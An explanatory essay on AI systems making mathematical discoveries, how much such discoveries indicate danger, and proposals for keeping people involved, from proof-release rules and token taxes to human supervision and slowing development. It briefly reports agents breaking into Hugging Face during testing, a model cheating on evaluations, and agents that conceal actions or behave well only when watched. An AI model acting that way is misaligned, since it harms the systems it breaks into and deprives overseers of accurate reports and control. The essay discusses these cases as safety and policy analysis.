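An AI's ability to make discoveries does not imply general ability. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks far better than any person could, and two of its creators shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. But AlphaFold can't write an email, and it doesn't want anything.

The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was general-purpose, and a model of that kind can also write programs and persuasive letters. This makes the comparison less comforting than it would be if a specialized system like AlphaFold had made the discoveries of 2026.

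A machine can check its attempts at a proof almost instantly, which may matter more. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and suggested that this might be because answers in those fields are easy to check. Plans for gaining power rarely offer such feedback, since an agent can't, for example, attempt a coup many times and keep the best attempt.

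Breaking into computers is an exception. An attacker can tell whether an attempt worked, and can often practise on a private copy of the target's software. Skill at checkable problems should therefore carry over to cybersecurity better than to politics or war, and the HAWK result suggests it does.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating intelligence as power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people became powerful through their tools rather than their raw intelligence. People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but without modern tools they could not have flattened a mountain. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that a long causal chain connects gains in capability to effects on society, because AI brings benefits and risks only once people deploy it. This leaves room along the way for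 audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

This is a good reason not to infer power from a theorem, but people can choose to shorten the chain between them. An agent that can write and run programs already has some of the tools it would need, and a company supplies the rest by connecting it to the payroll, the email server and the bank account. Discoveries could encourage people to grant this access. An executive who has read that a model solved a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years may be more willing to let it manage the warehouse, although the proof is no evidence that it would do so safely.

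### Can a machine discover without pursuing goals?

If the danger comes mainly from AI that acts, people might build AI that only explains. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, and his colleagues propose such a system, which they call a Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. If asked whether a drug would lower blood pressure, it might give a probability of 70 per cent and explain why. It would have no goal that depended on whether anyone took the drug. Scientists could use it in their research, and it could also serve as a guardrail, for example by blocking another AI agent's next action if that action seemed too likely to cause harm.

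The discoveries of 2026 raise a difficulty for this proposal because they came largely from agents, and nobody has yet produced comparable discoveries with a system like a Scientist AI. AlphaFold shows that a machine can discover things without agency when the task is prediction and there are many examples to learn from, but few open conjectures meet those conditions.

Still, these agents may have needed less agency than the word "agent" suggests. An agent looking for a proof chooses its next step, but almost all of its choices are about mathematics. A chess program also plans many moves ahead, but it doesn't try to win by acting outside the game. Someone could in principle attach a Scientist AI to a simple program that queries it for the most promising lemma, sends the answer to Lean and repeats. The combination would search for proofs even though neither part had the goal of finding one.

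The same trick also makes the proposal fragile. Someone could just as easily write a program that queries the Scientist AI for the action that would make the most money, carries it out and repeats, which would make the Scientist AI part of an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues' guardrail might catch harmful actions, but only if the programmer left it in place.

People could carry out each step themselves, but this would be slow. If a discovery took 10,000 steps of 10 seconds each, an agent working alone would finish in about 28 hours. Even if a person only approved each step, taking a minute each time, that would add 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. A company that expects a rival to use agents may not want to wait. In biology the delay would matter less, because experiments already take weeks and people often carry them out.

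A Scientist AI would do most to reduce the risk that a machine pursues harmful goals of its own. It would do less to reduce the risks from AI research, since people could use its answers to build more capable agents. It would do little about a recipe for ruin, because a system that explains nature honestly would also explain the dangerous parts unless someone had trained it to withhold them.

### How much should a discovery change anyone's mind?

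Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of evidence, helps quantify how strongly autonomous discovery indicates danger. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 advanced systems are dangerous, meaning that they would do serious harm given the access they are likely to get. In the same example, 95 per cent of the dangerous systems and 50 per cent of the harmless ones can make discoveries on their own.

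Among 100 systems, 19 of the 20 dangerous ones would make discoveries, and so would 40 of the 80 harmless ones. Of these 59 systems, 19 are dangerous, so if all you know about a system is that it has made a discovery, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 20 per cent to about 32 per cent. The discovery is therefore evidence of danger, but fairly weak evidence, because many harmless systems can make discoveries too.

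Now suppose a behaviour is ten times as likely in a dangerous system as in a harmless one. If half of the 20 dangerous systems and 5 per cent of the 80 harmless ones show it, that is 10 dangerous systems and 4 harmless ones. The chance that a system showing the behaviour is dangerous rises to 10 in 14, or about 71 per cent.

| What you observe | Dangerous systems (of 20) | Harmless systems (of 80) | Chance that the system is dangerous |
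|---|---|---|---|
| It makes a discovery | 19 | 40 | 32% |
| It can't make discoveries | 1 | 40 | 2% |
| It does something ten times likelier in a dangerous system | 10 | 4 | 71% |

As the middle row shows, with these numbers an inability to make discoveries is much stronger evidence of safety than a discovery is of danger. In practice, people should be careful with this evidence, because a system might hide what it can do, and one that can't make discoveries can still do harm if it controls something important.

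Stronger evidence would mostly concern what an agent tends to do. An agent might use a password nobody gave it, try to leave its closed test environment, conceal its actions, or behave well only when it seems to think someone is watching. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

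Some bad behaviour is less than ten times as likely in a dangerous system as in a harmless one. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating may only show that its training rewarded high scores, and METR noted that the wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat. If most harmless models cheat sometimes, cheating is also weak evidence of danger.

A discovery will also become weaker evidence of danger as discoveries become more common. If 90 per cent of harmless systems could make them, the chance that a system which made one is dangerous would be about 21 per cent, barely above the starting estimate. People learned something about what machines could do when one first disproved a famous conjecture, but when the thousandth does so, they will learn very little about whether it is safe.

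The answer also depends on a person's starting estimate. Someone who thinks that 1 per cent of advanced systems are dangerous should move to about 2 per cent after a discovery, and someone who starts at 60 per cent should move to about 74. They can agree about everything the machine did and still end up 72 percentage points apart, up from 59. Most of their disagreement is about how companies train these systems and what they connect them to, and a discovery provides little evidence about either.

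## What could preserve a human role, and would it work?

Making AI safe isn't enough to keep people involved, because even a perfectly safe machine could take their work. Other proposals try to protect people's work, influence, understanding or sense of purpose, but few protect more than one or two of these. For example, a grant may keep a mathematician employed without giving her any say in how society uses AI, and shares in an AI company may pay her bills but leave her with nothing worthwhile to do.

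The proposals also differ in how well they would survive competition. If a hospital keeps its human radiologists while its rivals save money by replacing theirs, it may eventually have to do the same or close. But a city can keep paying for an orchestra even if every other city plays recordings.

### Rules for releasing machines' proofs

The least demanding proposals aim to protect human understanding. When OpenAI approached some prominent mathematicians about setting up an advisory board, they instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. The group offers advice to all AI companies but has no power over them.

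AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 600 people, recommends the usual steps when a mathematician fully understands a machine's proof: posting the paper, submitting it to a journal and giving talks about it. If nobody understands the proof, the company should document how its model found it and pay for people to work it out. The company should pay more for more important and complex results, and existing nonprofits should decide who gets the money. According to Alonso's *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026), AGMAI also wants fair access to the technology so that science doesn't split into ranks.

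OpenAI released its 722 papers a week later. OpenAI said that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, but it followed only some of it.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Continued, saying it needs the tests to develop its tools |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own, and said it was exploring alternatives hosted by the community |
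| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning and the cost for each result | Summarised the reasoning for 10 results and estimated the computing used |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Published Lean versions of many, and promised more |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave figures for the number of problems attempted |
| Cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Promised to improve both in future releases |
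| Pay for human understanding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI mostly followed the advice that required little sacrifice, though it had only a week to act and may do better next time. Publishing Lean files hardly helps a rival, but if a company stopped testing its unreleased models on open problems, a competitor might solve the next famous one first. Companies are unlikely to accept the recommendation to stop such testing unless they all do so together or a law requires it.

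The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) thought OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central request. It called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, though it is unclear how much a boycott would achieve. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Woit argued in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that mathematicians should have to explain how they used AI agents, as experimental scientists describe their equipment. An anonymous reader replied that mathematicians had no leverage, because even a boycott by every academic would barely affect the companies' income. Another reader disagreed, arguing that companies that compete with their own customers may lose them. OpenAI's partial compliance suggests that mathematicians have some influence over its conduct, at least when the changes are easy to make.

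### Money for understanding

OpenAI said in October that its workshops and conferences would focus on understanding major results produced by AI, but it did not give a funding amount, dates or any indication of who would choose the participants. OpenAI has kept a similar promise before. In April it committed to supporting outside work on its economic policy ideas. In August it awarded grants to 14 projects led by independent organisations, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*.

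Even modest sums would pay for a lot of human time. Estimates of what OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes proof range from several million dollars to Woit's figure of more than $10 million. At the $40,000 postdoc salary that one young mathematician mentioned in the MIT survey, each million dollars would pay for 25 years of a postdoc's work. But a two-day workshop wouldn't give a postdoc a job, and many respondents said they would leave if explaining machines' proofs were the only work left. Company money could also lead mathematicians to study whatever the company wants to advertise, which is presumably why AGMAI wants nonprofits to distribute it.

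This funding would survive competition fairly well because it is small compared with what the companies spend on computing. But it depends on their goodwill, and a company short of cash could cut it suddenly. Machines may also get better at explaining their own proofs, which would improve understanding but take away the work that the funding was meant to support.

### Changing what earns a job

Universities could protect some mathematical careers by changing what they reward. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss this. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians stop placing the most value on being first to prove a result, especially when an AI tool could prove it with little effort. It also recommends giving credit for posing good questions, maintaining shared software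 and making machine proofs readable, as well as for independent proofs and partial progress, even if a machine has produced the same thing. Under these recommendations, Ines, who had six years of partial results when a machine proved her conjecture, would still get credit for them.

The summit also suggested that departments might let job applicants leave out their plans for future research. An applicant who describes a promising problem in 50 applications shares it with 50 committees, and any of their members could ask an AI to solve it. Terence Tao has said that OpenAI's October release disrupted some junior researchers' projects (EconoTimes, *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work*, 2026), and he warned that people might stop sharing problems they hope to solve.

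One department can't do much on its own. If ten of those 50 departments reward explanation and the other 40 still count theorems, the applicant has to keep producing theorems. Departments would have to change at about the same time, and the summit's report concedes that the changes may mean more work for faculty. Reading a candidate's explanations carefully takes longer than counting papers.

Mathematicians who avoid AI face a similar problem. In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares AI to doping. She describes how colleagues began by asking ChatGPT to check a bibliography and ended up asking it which calculation to do. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that mathematicians can choose whether and how to adopt AI. That is true of a professor with a permanent job, but a postdoc competing with people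 who use AI has much less choice. AI use is also harder to detect than doping, because sports authorities can test an athlete's blood but nobody can tell from a theorem whether its author had help.

Gallagher partly blames habits older than AI, such as giving prizes to a few people and rushing to publish. If she is right, banning AI would leave much of the problem in place. Harvard CMSA recommends keeping some ways of contributing that don't depend on AI, but young mathematicians will take them only if they lead to jobs.

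### Should public money follow results?

Governments could also pay people to do mathematics because it is worth doing. Aougab compares mathematics to speaking and dancing, which machines cannot take over completely as long as people exist. On this view, a research career matters mainly because it gives people time and resources to think. Aougab could therefore accept the end of the profession if everyone had a basic income large enough to let them do mathematics anyway.

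One objection is that taxpayers fund research to get results, so the money should go to whoever or whatever produces them. András Juhász of Oxford takes a moderate version of this position in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He also fears for mathematicians' jobs, but thinks colleagues often confuse that fear with the purpose of research. He thinks the goal should be more public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. He would preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

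The objection is convincing when a government is paying for a result. A health ministry that wants a vaccine should not pay immunologists to find one slowly if a machine can find it quickly. But governments also pay for school sports and orchestras, which nobody expects to produce such results. They can value mathematicians for similar reasons, as well as for teaching and for checking that machines have answered the right question. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) argues that human understanding can grow even as machines rely on it less to produce new mathematics, but that this growth may stall if universities don't adapt.

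Mathematics might get much less money if it had to compete with the arts for funding. In 2024 the US government gave about $9 billion to the National Science Foundation and $207 million to the National Endowment for the Arts. Even if people were persuaded that mathematics is worth funding as a human practice, that funding could support far fewer mathematicians than universities employ now.

International competition is less of a threat. As long as companies publish their machines' theorems, a country that pays for human mathematicians gets those theorems too, so it loses only the money it spends. The mathematicians would have time to pursue what they love. That may be enough for those who enjoy the work for its own sake, but perhaps not for those who wanted to be needed, and some would feel they were only playing one of Suits's games.

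In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog, Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that asking what will happen to mathematics makes mathematicians spectators. He thinks they should instead ask what they want to happen. Aaronson introduces the idea as a last stronghold, in which people decide which mathematics is interesting. No machine can overrule people about what interests them, but mathematicians will be paid to pursue those interests only if funders share them.

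### Keeping people at the controls

Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, expects more work for people, including mathematicians. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) argues that nobody fully understands how the leading AI systems work, so every industry will need skilled people to keep them under control, and there may not be enough of them. Loh thinks it is fine for AI to exceed human abilities as long as people can still control it.

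Having people supervise AI would protect both their work and their influence, but a company without supervisors will operate more cheaply and quickly until something goes wrong. A law can remove that advantage. For example, large passenger planes must have two pilots, and airlines accept the expense because their competitors have to pay it too. The rule will be harder to defend if software becomes safer than the second pilot. Supervisors must also understand the machine well enough to catch its mistakes, or they will approve whatever it does.

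Kulveit and colleagues, who set out the theory of gradual disempowerment, propose such laws as part of a broader programme. They want governments to require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support people's participation in the economy. To strengthen people's influence, they also propose faster, more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that faithfully argue for the people they represent. They expect restrictions on AI to be hard to maintain if each country or company imposes them alone.

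Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure how much influence people still have. The share of national income that goes to workers is a familiar measure, but it might give little warning. In the earlier example of a research project that sells for $3,000, experts still receive $2,500, or 83 per cent, when machines do nine-tenths of the work. Once machines can do the rest for $50, the experts' share drops to 9 per cent at most. The researchers also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. These measures could show a change earlier, but companies would have to report them honestly, and someone would have to act on the results.

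*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) presents a simulation in which institutions lose the ability to recover human control after 15 to 20 years. Letting people contest decisions and reserving some attention for long-term problems only delays this to 25 to 35 years. Sahoo therefore proposes stronger safeguards: protecting some budgets in the constitution and requiring people to deliberate over certain decisions even if this is slow. The simulation is weak evidence because its results depend on Sahoo's assumptions about how institutions decay, not on observations of real ones. It also leaves out what people might do with the extra decade or so.

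### Taxing AI

Governments that rely on taxing wages could run short of money if machines did most of the work. *Position*, the paper that compares AI economies to oil states, uses a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show how short. The most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of the whole economy, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how sharply taxable work falls when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and owners receive 40 per cent of income, the maximum is about 46 per cent. If they receive 90 per cent, it is less than 10 per cent.

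The paper proposes a tax on tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that charges a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centres, and countries without their own AI companies would get some of the money.

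Companies might lie about how many tokens they sell, but cloud providers, which run many of the models, could keep an independent count. If that failed, officials could charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort they could inspect the model itself. According to the paper, nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two reliably. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers would be even harder to tax, because it doesn't buy tokens.

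A tax on the number of calculations would be easier to check. But if a company found a way to write the same text with half as many calculations, its tax bill would halve even though the text would displace just as much human work.

Either tax would raise money more effectively than it would save jobs. If a machine can do $40 worth of human work for $2, a 10 per cent tax raises its price to only $2.20. The tax would have to be 1,900 per cent to match the person's price. The proposed token tax would also exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. A law firm that replaced its clerks with AI might therefore pay nothing, while a student who used a chatbot for help with an essay would pay the tax.

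Other countries could also resist the tax. The United States threatened tariffs on countries that taxed digital services, many of which come from American companies. The paper suggests that a group such as the European Union could withstand that pressure better than one country. But even a successful tax would leave the government dependent on AI companies for revenue instead of on its citizens' work, and people worry about a similar dependence in oil states. The paper proposes passing the tax soon, while governments still have a reason to listen to workers.

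### Owning a share

Wider ownership would let people benefit from automation without slowing it down, so it should survive competition better than rules that protect jobs. One option is a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays everyone a dividend. If it could safely spend 4 per cent of its value each year, the fund would need $500,000 per person to pay everyone $20,000 a year. Norway's oil fund, among the largest in the world, holds more than $300,000 per citizen after decades of saving.

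People might also lose the dividend if they had no other source of power. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when the state had a large deficit, the governor vetoed about half the money, which cut each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend, but legislators did not return to the old formula.

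Alaskans could vote, move away and withhold their labour, but they still couldn't fully protect their dividend. People who can only vote might do worse. Ownership is a good remedy for lost income, but people need political power to keep what they own. Voting shares would also give them some influence over the company, though millions of small shareholders rarely act together.

### Slowing down

Some people inside the industry want more time. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government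 block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge has some basis because a rich company can afford inspections that might ruin a small one. But the waiting period would mostly restrict the leading companies, including Amodei's own.

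These proposals are mainly meant to prevent dangerous AI, and they would do little about displacement. If a company takes six months to build each model, a 90-day wait extends that to about nine months, so a change that would have taken five years takes seven and a half. Most of today's researchers would still face the same loss a little later. If research careers last 40 years, about 81 per cent of today's researchers would still be working when the change was complete, compared with 88 per cent without the wait.

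But people could use the time to create a public fund or pass a tax while governments still need their work, and universities could change how they hire before a generation of students leaves. If nobody uses the delay, it only postpones displacement. A delay also works only if rivals abroad slow down too, which is presumably why the letter asked for an international effort.

| Proposal | Loss it addresses | Main weakness | Evidence so far |
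|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for releasing machines' proofs | Understanding | Companies can ignore the costly ones | OpenAI followed some of the advice and kept testing unreleased models |
| Company money for understanding | Understanding, and some work | Depends on goodwill | OpenAI has promised workshops but named no sum |
| Broader credit in hiring | Work | Departments have to change together | Recommended by 32 mathematicians in October |
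| Public money for human mathematics | Meaning, and some work | May support far fewer people | Governments already fund the arts, but much less than science |
| Human supervisors | Work and influence | Companies without them are cheaper unless the law requires them | Airlines accept a rule requiring two pilots |
| Measures of human influence | Influence | Some would give little warning, and none helps unless people act | A simulation in which ordinary safeguards only delay the loss |
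| Token taxes | Income, and so some influence | Hard to audit, and too small to save jobs | Digital services taxes led to threats of tariffs |
| Public ownership of AI capital | Income, and so some influence | People need other power to keep it | Alaska has paid a dividend since 1982 but halved it in 2016 |
| Slower development | All four, but only for a time | Rivals may not slow down | More than 1,100 employees signed the letter |
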